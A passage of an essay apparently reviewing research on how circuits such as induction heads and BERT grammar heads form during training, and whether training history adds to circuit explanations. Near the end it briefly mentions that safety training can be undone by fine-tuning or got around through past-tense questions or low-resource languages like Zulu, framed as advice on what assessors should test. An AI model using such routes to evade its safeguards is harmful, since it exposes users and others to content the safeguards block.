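The heads that became sinks no longer mattered, but the duplicate-token head in the last row, which attends to the previous occurrence of the current token, still mattered a good deal. Xu argues that finding the previous occurrence is itself a step in induction, so this head changed roles but stayed in the circuit. Another head in OLMoE supports this. It was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint and never showed the induction pattern, yet removing it caused a 3.2-point drop, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. A search based on the induction pattern alone would miss both heads.

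The evidence for this is still limited. Xu studied one training run per model, and only OLMoE had induction heads that turned into duplicate-token heads. The final models predicted B correctly only 4 to 5% of the time, so a drop of 3 percentage points removes most of their accuracy. But chance differences between control heads could also amount to several points, so Xu compared each result with four to eight sets of control heads.

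The low accuracy also complicates Xu's conclusion that the ability is stable while the heads change. Removing the early heads lowered accuracy by about 10 points when the circuit first formed, so accuracy must have been at least that high then. On this test, the function partly moved to other heads and partly faded. Tigges and colleagues' name task is a clearer example of a function moving, because performance stayed the same while other heads replaced the original ones.

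The third case, a structure that stays but is no longer used, is the hardest to establish. Nguyen and Reddy's equations show how it could arise. If the penalty applies only to w, nothing reduces β, so the head would keep attending to the matching item even after it had almost stopped copying the label. Its attention pattern would look like that of a working head, and only ablation would reveal the difference. To call the head vestigial, researchers would also have to show that it once mattered. Neurons that respond to a single class of images may be a real example, and researchers have tested them by preventing them from forming.

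## Experiments that alter a structure during training

Researchers can test whether a later ability depends on a structure by preventing the structure from forming or making it form early. Naomi Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* compares this with weaker kinds of evidence. Observational evidence comes from seeing a structure and an ability together, correlational evidence from natural variation between models, and causal evidence from changing the structure. Researchers can gather each kind from finished models or across training.

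The prinia is an African bird whose eggs have markings unique to each mother. Evidence indicates that these markings help the bird recognise the eggs that cuckoo finches leave in its nest. For example, when a species that suffers from such parasites spread to islands without them, its eggs gradually lost their intricate markings. Naturalists who looked only at the eggs had earlier taken the markings for camouflage.

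Saphra's main example from AI is a group of attention heads in BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Five of the six cells below use this example. The other, on correlation across training, uses *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026), which compares language models that had received different early training.

| | Finished models | Across training |
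|---|---|---|
| Observational | BERT has heads that attend to grammatically related words. | The heads appear shortly before a jump in grammatical ability. |
| Correlational | Among 25 models, those whose heads follow grammar more closely are no better at grammar. | Models that began with induction heads lost most of their lead once an ordinary model formed its own. |
| Causal | Removing these heads does more damage than removing others. | Stopping the heads from forming prevents the jump in ability. |

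In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Saphra uses the title phrase for methods that examine only a model's final state and ignore how training produced it. A part of a finished model may be a useless side effect of training, and removing a part may do damage only because it disturbs the layers that follow. Saphra accepts that examining a finished model is enough for simple claims, such as which neurons respond to a given property. She also accepts that causal claims require interventions, so watching training is not enough to support them.

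### Attention heads that follow grammar

In "the bird builds ugly nests", "ugly" describes "nests", and "nests" is the object of "builds". One head in BERT may link adjectives to their nouns, and another may link verbs to their objects. Chen and colleagues, in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT from three sets of random weights and measured two things at each checkpoint:

- **Structure:** how often the best head for each grammatical relation gave its strongest attention to the right word.
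- **Grammatical ability:** how often the model preferred the correct sentence in pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself".

The structure score jumped near step 20,000, at the start of a steep drop in the loss that lasted until about step 30,000. Grammatical ability jumped just after the structure score levelled off. To test whether this order reflected a dependence, the researchers added a term to the loss:

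L = L(prediction) + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically related words, and γ(i, j) measures the strongest attention that any head gives between words i and j. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it.

The reward made both jumps happen earlier, and a penalty throughout training prevented both. This is much stronger evidence than the comparison of 25 finished models, which found no significant correlation between structure and either grammatical ability or loss. Saphra suggests that random variation between those models may have been too small to affect their behaviour.

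| Change to training | Loss at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar at 100,000 steps | Grammar at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Reward throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |
| Penalty throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Penalty for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |

The penalised models scored above the 50% expected from random guessing on grammar, so they still learned some of it in another way. The rewarded models did well on grammar but were much worse at predicting words, so strengthening a useful structure can harm the model as a whole.

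Another drawback of a permanent penalty is that poor grammar could reflect a lack of information rather than a missed stage of training, since the penalty always discourages the network from passing information between related words. Temporary penalties separate these two explanations. When the researchers lifted the penalty after a long enough period, the network was free to form the heads, but the usual jump in structure did not occur.

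### Why brief suppression helped for a while

With the penalty, the loss began to fall steeply at about step 6,000, much earlier than in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues inferred that the network was learning a different strategy, which relied more on distant words. Two findings supported this inference. The penalised models improved at filling gaps in long passages before they improved on short ones, and their attention depended less on how far apart two words were.

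If the grammar heads normally compete with this strategy, suppressing them briefly could let the network learn useful patterns that it would otherwise miss. Penalizing them for the first 3,000 steps had this effect, and the grammar heads then formed sooner and more strongly than usual. But the models were worst when the researchers lifted the penalty during the transition, at around step 6,000.

Brief suppression made training faster, but the benefit was small and temporary. At 100,000 steps the loss was 1.75 instead of 1.77, with a standard error of 0.01 for each, and by 300,000 steps both versions had a loss of 1.55. The explanation is less certain than the result, because the researchers did not identify the parts of the network that carry out the competing strategy.

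### Neurons that matter most at the start

Structures can also matter early and then lose their importance. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied neurons that respond mainly to one class of image. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

(m − r) / (m + r)

where m is its average activity for its favourite class and r its average activity for all the others. A neuron with m = 3 and r = 1 has a selectivity of 0.5.

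In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). In the early and middle layers, it fell over the next few epochs, but not to zero. Removing the most selective neurons from these layers after training did less damage than removing neurons at random. Removing them in the first epochs did more damage than removing them later, but still less than removing neurons at random.

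The researchers then added a penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers, at different times:

| When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start onward | Much lower, with no recovery after 60 epochs |
| During the first four epochs only | Lower at first, but recovered by epoch 20 |
| From the end of the first epoch onward, or later | Almost none |

Ranadive and colleagues concluded that selective neurons are vestigial, meaning that they are necessary early in training and remain after the network has stopped depending on them. The last row supports the claim that the network stops depending on them, but the middle row weakens the claim that they are necessary early, because a network that missed the early rise in selectivity still caught up. Early selectivity may speed up learning without being necessary for the final result.

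The penalty was also very strong. At an average selectivity of 0.3, it would add 6 to the loss, nearly as much as the entire loss of an untrained network guessing among 1,000 classes (about 6.9). Rewarding selectivity at the start also harmed learning, and both the penalty and the reward made the network predict a few classes too often. Some of the harm may therefore come from the network being sensitive to any strong disturbance at that time. An equally strong penalty on an unrelated property would help test this.

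### Clamping the parts of an induction head

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh and colleagues gave a model ready-made parts of a circuit to find out why the full circuit forms suddenly. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on sequences such as A 0 B 1 A, where A and B are pictures and the correct answer is 0. Each picture's label changed at random between sequences, so the model had to copy the label from the context. The model first learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, then stopped improving until induction heads formed.

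The researchers call their method clamping. It works as follows:

1. Divide the circuit into separate computations, such as attending to the previous token or copying a label to the output.
2. Choose one or more of them, and work out what a perfect version would produce for each sequence.
3. Train the network from random weights, but substitute the perfect result at every step. Gradients continue to change everything else.
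4. Examine the loss curve. A plateau followed by a drop suggests that the remaining parts still depend on one another. A curve that falls smoothly from the start suggests that only one part is left.

For example, to clamp the matching step, researchers set a second-layer head's attention to 1 on the correct label and 0 everywhere else. Copying weights from a finished network would have worked less well, because each network stores the same information along different directions in its vectors. A second layer learned much faster from a finished first layer when both had started from the same random initialization.

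The reasoning in step 4 comes from a small model that must learn three vectors whose product matches a target. The table replaces each vector with a single number, and the product of the three numbers should reach 1. Unclamped numbers start at 0.1, and clamped numbers equal 1.

| Numbers left to learn | Initial growth rate of the product | Time until the product reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.0003 | 9.1 |
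| Two | 0.02 | 2.3 |
| One | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The three rows behave like deep linear networks with three, two and one layers, so only the last has no plateau.

Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern in the transformer:

| Clamped | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| The first layer's record of the previous token | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 |
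| Copying | The record and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 |
| The record and matching | Copying | Smooth fall |
| The record and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth fall |

They concluded that three parts interact: the record of the previous token, the match between query and key, and the copying of the label. Each part barely helps until the others work, so all three improve slowly at first and then speed one another up. These parts correspond to the numbers α, β and γ in the later derivation by Muşat and colleagues. Earlier explanations focused on the record and the match, on the assumption that copying was easy.

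The experiments also showed why some datasets delay the head's formation. More kinds of picture slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. In ordinary training, either change delayed the drop in loss, so the loss curve alone could not show which part was responsible.

Copying can be learned smoothly by itself, but the researchers could see this only by supplying perfect matching throughout training. When they instead inserted perfect matching into each checkpoint of an ordinary run, the loss still dropped suddenly. Copying had developed alongside poor matching in that run, which affected its progress, so the checkpoints did not show how copying is learned by itself.

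The evidence that the parts interact is stronger than the evidence that there are exactly three of them. None of the clamps left the network with only the first layer's record to learn, so the experiments do not show that this part is also learned smoothly. The main results held across five sets of random starting weights.

### Side effects, compensation and cost

A clamp can change more than its target. When Singh and colleagues forced every first-layer head to attend to the previous token, learning slowed greatly, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying. When they clamped the first layer's record, they also separated two kinds of information that usually share one list, which made the second layer's task easier.

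Penalties have the same problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty might have changed some other structure closely tied to the grammar heads. Biderman and colleagues describe the experiment as confirming that internal grammatical structure led to the later gain in ability. That is a reasonable reading, but the result does not show whether the gain came from these heads or from something that changes with them.

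Networks can also compensate when researchers block a structure. Singh and colleagues trained the small transformer eight times, each time with a different one of the eight heads in its second layer as the only working head. Every version learned the task, though later than the full network. In another experiment, they forced a head to attend only to the wrong label, and the network learned to copy both labels from the context and subtract the wrong one. An ability that survives when a structure is blocked may therefore still come from that structure in ordinary training.

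Each intervention needs a new training run, or several to compare random starting weights and include controls. Singh and colleagues could train their transformer in about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. They estimate that a clamped training step takes about three times as much compute as the corresponding measurement on a checkpoint, but clamped networks may need fewer steps. It is unknown whether that saving would make the method practical for a large language model.

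### Interventions on language models

For larger models, researchers have mostly changed the training signal or the starting weights. *Patterning* (2026) reports that giving repeated patterns more weight in a small language model's training data produced earlier and stronger induction heads. Giving them less weight delayed the circuit or prevented it from forming. This links the circuit to the data, but the same change could affect anything else the model learns from repetition.

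*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* applied a similar idea to models with a billion parameters. The researchers left the text unchanged but ignored the loss on any token that completed a repeated pair, which was 31.7% of tokens, so predicting those tokens by copying did not lower the loss. As a control, they trained another model while ignoring the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens. After 5,000 steps, accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens was 93.7% with ordinary training, 93.5% in the control and 13.3% with the targeted change.

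They then tested 34 tasks that cannot in general be solved by copying, such as naming Egypt's capital after examples for Greece and China.

| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy when no example contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.6% | 15.1% |
| No loss on repeated pairs | 19.5% | 22.1% |

Some tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples. The ordinary model benefited from copying it, so its accuracy fell when the researchers excluded such examples. On this stricter test, both models acquired the ability at about the same point in training.

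This is strong evidence that learning such tasks from examples does not require the usual sudden formation of induction heads. The altered model still developed some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, so the tasks may still depend on them. The model also became worse at continuing repeated natural text during training, so it may have learned to avoid repetition as well as failing to learn copying. The main comparison used one random seed per condition, though a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

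Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In this experiment, that score rose suddenly only in the ordinary model. When the researchers calculated it using only tokens that copying could not predict, it did not rise suddenly in either model. The jump that Olsson and colleagues found therefore mostly reflects copying, and is weak evidence of when a model learns other uses of its context.

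Conversely, Fittschen and colleagues gave models an induction circuit at the start. They trained a 127-million-parameter model on 100 million words of English, then replaced its token vectors and output layer with random ones and trained it on new English text. After 30 million words, it predicted text considerably better than a model trained from random weights. To find out which parts produced this advantage, they copied some parts into randomly initialized models and replaced others with random weights.

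| Starting weights | Share of the advantage |
|---|---|
| Everything from the trained model | 100% |
| Its first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% |
| Its first layer and six other heads | 37% |
| Everything except the first layer and the six circuit heads | 6% |
| A circuit built by hand | 102% |

The hand-built circuit is the most informative case because its success shows that the circuit alone can provide the whole advantage at this stage. The researchers set its weights using a few measurements of how the trained model handled random tokens, and they copied no weights that might contain knowledge of English.

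The advantage shrank as ordinary models formed their own induction heads. By 300 million words, models first trained on an artificial bracket language were ahead of those first trained on English, although training on brackets had not produced an induction circuit in them.

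## What a training history adds to a circuit account

Suppose two engineers have copies of the same language model. One trained it and kept every checkpoint, and the other downloaded only the final weights. Both copies give the same next-token probabilities for any text, and ablating a head has the same effect on both. The first engineer can't learn anything about the model's outputs from her checkpoints that the second couldn't learn by running the model.

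### Why the final weights can seem to be enough

In symbols, the argument is

P(output | input, weights, history) = P(output | input, weights)

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that a network is "entirely defined by its low-level facts". Where the weights came from doesn't affect what they compute. Someone could type a = 1 and b = 1 into the two-weight network and get the same function that gradient descent finds. The induction circuit that Fittschen and colleagues built by hand worked as well as one formed by training.

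The argument even covers further training. Each step of gradient descent depends only on the current weights and the next batch, so fine-tuning both engineers' copies on the same batches would change them in the same way. Adam also uses running averages of past gradients, but an engineer can save those along with the weights.

Some definitions of the field leave training history out as well. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a narrow technical sense of mechanistic interpretability as the search for the causal mechanisms that turn a network's input into its output. This excludes training, which is over before the input arrives. Saphra and Wiegreffe also note that people usually simplify causal explanations by keeping only the causes closest to the outcome. Training history may still be worth knowing even if it falls outside the field's definition.

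### Questions that the weights leave open

The equation applies only to someone who already has the weights and wants to know what they will output. It does not explain why training produced those weights. In the two-weight network, every pair with ab = 1 computes the same function, and gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so the starting weights determine which pair training reaches:

| Start (a, b) | End (a, b) |
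|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 0.5, 0.1 | 1.06, 0.94 |
| 2, 0 | 2.06, 0.49 |

The last pair of final weights shows that a² − b² was 4 at the start, but not whether training started at (2, 0) or (2.0025, 0.1), because both starting points lead to the same final weights. So the final weights are enough to predict outputs, but they do not preserve the full training history.

A circuit account of one model also doesn't show whether another training run would have produced the same circuit. According to Biderman and colleagues, researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small usually don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium, or in a copy trained from a different random seed. They cite Rivière and Trott, who found that the heads most responsible for telling apart the senses of a word were in different layers for different seeds. Researchers could settle this for existing models by examining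 many of them after training, but they need a theory of training to answer it for data or settings that nobody has tried.

The question "why did this circuit form?" can mean two things. Biderman and colleagues illustrate this with data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. One method estimates what would happen if the data were reshuffled and the model trained again. Another estimates each example's effect on this particular model in the actual run. The results can differ because examples near the end of training have more influence. A text that happened to come last may have shaped this model strongly, although it would matter little on average over random orders.

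### Choosing between descriptions of the same weights

Researchers can have all the weights and still disagree about what a network is doing. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit could be read as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 descriptions.

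Larger networks had more descriptions. The median was 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer and about 910,000 with five. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer descriptions, but the decline levelled off after four tasks.

The weights may still contain the necessary information, since they fix the activity of every neuron, and the tests may be too permissive. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a description to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving out any component. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's activity layer by layer. Both proposals need only the finished network. Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that having several descriptions does no harm if each one lets people predict and control the network.

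They also tested whether different training conditions would reduce the number of descriptions. Adding noise to the inputs left fewer perfect circuits but more interpretations overall, and they concluded that training conditions alone were unlikely to solve the problem. They compared networks trained in different ways, but did not examine whether the record of one training run could help choose between descriptions of its final weights.

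A record of training could provide some evidence about whether a circuit description is correct. If a description says that a certain neuron detects whether either input is on, a researcher could check whether the neuron began to do this as the loss fell. Finding that it did would support the description, but finding otherwise would not refute it, because a part can change its mechanism during training, as many function vector heads did.

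The simplest historical check needs only one extra checkpoint, the random starting weights. Biderman and colleagues cite studies of sparse autoencoders, which divide a network's activity into features, and saliency maps, which highlight the most influential parts of an input. Both methods gave plausible interpretations of untrained networks. An interpretation that is just as convincing before training as after is poor evidence of something the network learned.

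### Capacities that training did not target

Neuroscientists use history as evidence in a similar way. They often train a network on a task that animals can do, then compare its activity with brain recordings. In one well-known case, a network trained to classify objects predicted 48.5% of the variance in neuronal responses in a monkey's visual cortex. Some neuroscientists explain such matches by saying that the brain and the network were optimized for similar tasks.

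Elber-Dorozko, in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, warns against assuming that every capacity had its own optimizing process. A scientist who has never seen a light bulb might notice that it gives off heat and build a radiator to model it. Both warm up when connected to electricity, so measurements of the two would correlate. But the bulb produces heat as a side effect of producing light, and the radiator cannot explain how the bulb does this.

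A capacity can also be too narrow to have its own history. A network trained only to tell zebras from tigers might call anything black and white a zebra. People are unlikely to use that rule, because they also have to tell zebras from chessboards and pedestrian crossings.

Both warnings apply to circuits, although Elber-Dorozko writes about brains. Developers train language models to predict text in general, not to complete sentences about John and Mary. If researchers choose that task and search for the components it needs, they will usually find some, but this does not show that training built them as a unit or for that task. Elber-Dorozko cites a study in which Jonas and Kording analysed a microprocessor with standard neuroscience methods. They found transistors that seemed to serve a single video game, such as Donkey Kong, although the chip's designers had made no transistors for particular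 games.

A derivation that studies a circuit in isolation may correctly explain how the circuit forms in a small model but not how it forms in a language model. The parts of an induction circuit, for example, formed in one order in Muşat and colleagues' small transformer and in the reverse order in language models, where previous-token heads may have other uses.

Elber-Dorozko does not claim that a system's history determines what it computes. Two systems with different histories can work in the same way, and philosophers have imagined a "swamp-person" who comes into existence by accident, with no history. Such cases almost never occur, so history is still useful evidence about real brains. Researchers need this evidence less for neural networks, because they can inspect every weight and repeat any experiment.

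### Whether the derivations are causal explanations

Whether a derivation gives the causes of a circuit depends partly on what counts as a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* (2001) describes one family of theories that treats causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects". In the philosopher James Woodward's version, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Hitchcock and Woodward require that the intervention affect Y only through X. For example, moving a barometer's needle does not change the weather, so the reading does not cause the storm. On their view, a good explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different.

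The exact solution for deep linear networks answers many such questions. Take a mode of strength 1 with a starting strength of 0.001:

| Intervention | Half-learning time |
|---|---|
| None | 3.45 |
| Double the mode's strength | 1.90 |
| Multiply its starting strength by ten | 2.30 |
| Remove the hidden layer | 0.69 |

A researcher can carry out each intervention by rescaling one pattern in the targets, rescaling the starting weights or changing the architecture. Jacot and colleagues also analyze the effect of starting scale in a deep linear network with w units per layer and starting weights of variance w^(−γ). For very wide networks, training starts close to a best solution and far from any saddle point if γ is below 1, but close to a saddle point and far from any best solution if γ is above 1. With 10,000 units per layer, γ = 0.5 means typical starting weights of about 0.1, and γ = 2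 means about 0.0001. On the interventionist view, the starting scale is therefore a cause of the plateaus.

Intervening on a single mode is harder in real data. In the table of living things, changing one entry so that the canary no longer flies changes three of the four strengths, from 2.65, 1.73 and 1 to 2.60, 1.67 and 0.65. Removing a thousand documents from a language model's training data would change far more patterns at once. We can use the equations to calculate the effect of changing one strength alone, but an experiment on text can only approximate that change.

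The theorem about embedded fixed points shows that wider networks contain the zero-gradient points of narrower ones. Zhang and colleagues note that the construction depends only on the architecture and works for any training set, although the data determine where these points are. *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory* (2025) proves a similar result for networks that store and retrieve patterns, also by copying units.

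This looks more like a mathematical constraint than a cause. Philosophers often compare such cases with a mother who fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among three children. She fails however she goes about it, because 23 is not divisible by three. *Explanatory abstractions* (2016) argues that even this explanation shows what the outcome depends on, since she could have succeeded with 21 or 24 strawberries. The theorem's conditions could also have been different. It assumes that all units in a layer perform the same operation, and copying a unit would not work if every neuron performed a different one.

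Woodward (2018), in *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation*, considers loosening his own criteria to include such cases. An explanation would still have to show what would have been different under other conditions, but the reasons could be mathematical. On this view, the theorem explains something about training without identifying a cause.

There is also a case for calling the theorem causal. Training slows down near saddle points, so the theorem describes the conditions under which the causes operate. But nobody can intervene on a theorem. A failed test would also mean something different under each reading. If doubling a mode's strength did not shorten the wait, the equations would be wrong about that network. If an embedded fixed point turned out to have a large gradient, the researcher would look for a mistake in the code or an assumption that did not hold.

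Researchers need both results to explain a particular plateau. The theorem shows that the wide network has a saddle point where training could stall. But a network with large random starting weights has the same saddle points, and its training usually stays far from them, so only the starting weights explain why one run stalled and another did not.

### Modes and effective units, or named heads

If the best explanation is the one that answers the most what-if questions, adding detail should always improve an explanation. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, raises this as a difficulty for interventionism, because high-level explanations mention fewer of the features on which an outcome depends. By that standard, a description of how every weight affects every update, which nobody could understand, would explain a circuit better than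 a formula with one singular value.

A better reason to prefer the formula is that it applies to more than one run. Biderman and colleagues argue that a scientific theory shouldn't make claims like "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" if a different neuron detects them in the next run. They want theories to describe mechanisms at a level where the description stays the same across runs.

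Theories of training rarely refer to particular heads. They describe modes, effective units and frequencies, which many different arrangements of neurons or heads can implement. In a deep linear network, rotating the hidden layer's activity changes what every neuron does without affecting the outputs or the learning times. In language models, the heads that carry out a function can change while the function persists. A training history can therefore explain what a circuit does and when it formed without explaining where it is. Circuit accounts still need to identify particular heads, because a researcher has to remove a particular head to test what it does.

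Consider three claims about an imaginary language model:

| Claim | Likely explanation | Would it be true of another run? |
|---|---|---|
| The model continues repeated phrases. | Its training text contains many repetitions. | Almost certainly |
| It learned to do so early in training. | The pattern is common, and the settings allow it to be learned quickly. | Probably, with similar data and settings |
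| Head 5 in layer 6 does most of the copying. | That head happened to start with suitable weights. | Probably not |

The last row shows that training history can sometimes explain a circuit's location. In linear attention, for example, a researcher who knew the starting weights could often predict which head would learn first. But those weights are set at random, so this explanation doesn't help find the circuit in another model. Location can also change within the same setup, as it did when Singh and colleagues retrained their transformer with some of its heads disabled.

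The mismatch disappears if each layer has only one head. In the transformer that Muşat and colleagues reduced to 19 numbers, each of the three important numbers belongs to a part that would also appear in a circuit account. In a larger model, researchers could add up how strongly all the heads attend to the token after an earlier match, and compare this total with the theory. The total could rise smoothly even while individual heads started and stopped attending to that token.

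### Learning mechanics as physics, interpretability as biology

Simon and colleagues accept this division of labour, calling learning mechanics the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability its biology. They expect theories of training to describe aggregate quantities, much as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas from its volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules. They also expect such theories to explain little about meaning by themselves, since nobody can write down an equation for what makes a picture show a dog.

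One proposal is to use theory to test the assumptions behind circuit research, including that features correspond to directions in a network's activity and that each circuit occupies particular components. Deep linear networks are already a counterexample to the second assumption, since a mode need not belong to any particular neuron.

Simon and colleagues also hope that learning mechanics will play the part that evolution plays in biology, where nothing is said to make sense except in the light of evolution. The order of discovery counts against the strong claim that a circuit makes sense only in light of its training. Olsson and colleagues could explain how an induction head works before anyone had derived how it forms, and the derivations for induction heads and modular addition both started from circuits that other researchers had already found. The weaker claim that some structures look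 pointless until one knows their history is more convincing. For example, induction heads remained in Singh and colleagues' transformer after it had stopped learning new labels from the context.

Biderman and colleagues measure progress by which of three things researchers can do. The easiest is to predict a property of a model before training ends. Developers can already predict the final loss of a large model from smaller ones. The next is to notice that training is going wrong and correct it, and the hardest is to design a training procedure that reliably produces a chosen property.

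Predicting anything more specific is difficult, even with a good idea of the cause. The researchers who released the Pythia models suspected that a model would be more likely to memorise text it saw late in training. They found no effect of order in their first experiments, and only later studies with better methods confirmed the idea. Designing training to produce a chosen result is harder still. For example, a developer might want an image generator to show women in each profession in the proportions given by US labour statistics. Matching those proportions in the training images is not enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that works.

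All three abilities depend on circuit accounts when the property is a circuit. Chen and colleagues could penalise BERT's grammar heads during training only because earlier research had described what such heads attend to. Without such a description, a researcher trying to prevent a mechanism from forming would have nothing to measure.

### Assessing finished models

People who decide whether to buy, release or regulate a model have to judge the finished product. They often have no checkpoints or training data, and they may have to decide within weeks. Two models with identical weights carry the same risks in the same use, however carefully each was developed. Biderman and colleagues discuss a related view they call safety pragmatism. Its supporters favour fixing harmful behaviour after training because companies will not wait for a deeper theory before releasing models.

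Biderman and colleagues agree that such fixes are often necessary but argue that they tend to be fragile. Further training on harmless data can undo a model's safety training, and users can sometimes get around it by asking about the past or by writing in a language with little training data. Some fixes do not change the model. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. A circuit account of the model would miss this fix. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out more generally that mechanistic interpretability explains models, while people use systems built around them.

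Testing the finished product can reveal all of these failures, so they do not show that assessors need a training history. The history is more useful for deciding what to test. The weights determine the model's response to every possible input, but nobody can try every input. The training data can suggest where the model is likely to fail. For example, if only a small part of the safety training was in Zulu, an assessor has a good reason to try harmful requests in Zulu.

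Unlike assessors, developers planning their next model have to choose its data, starting weights and optimizer before it has final weights to examine.
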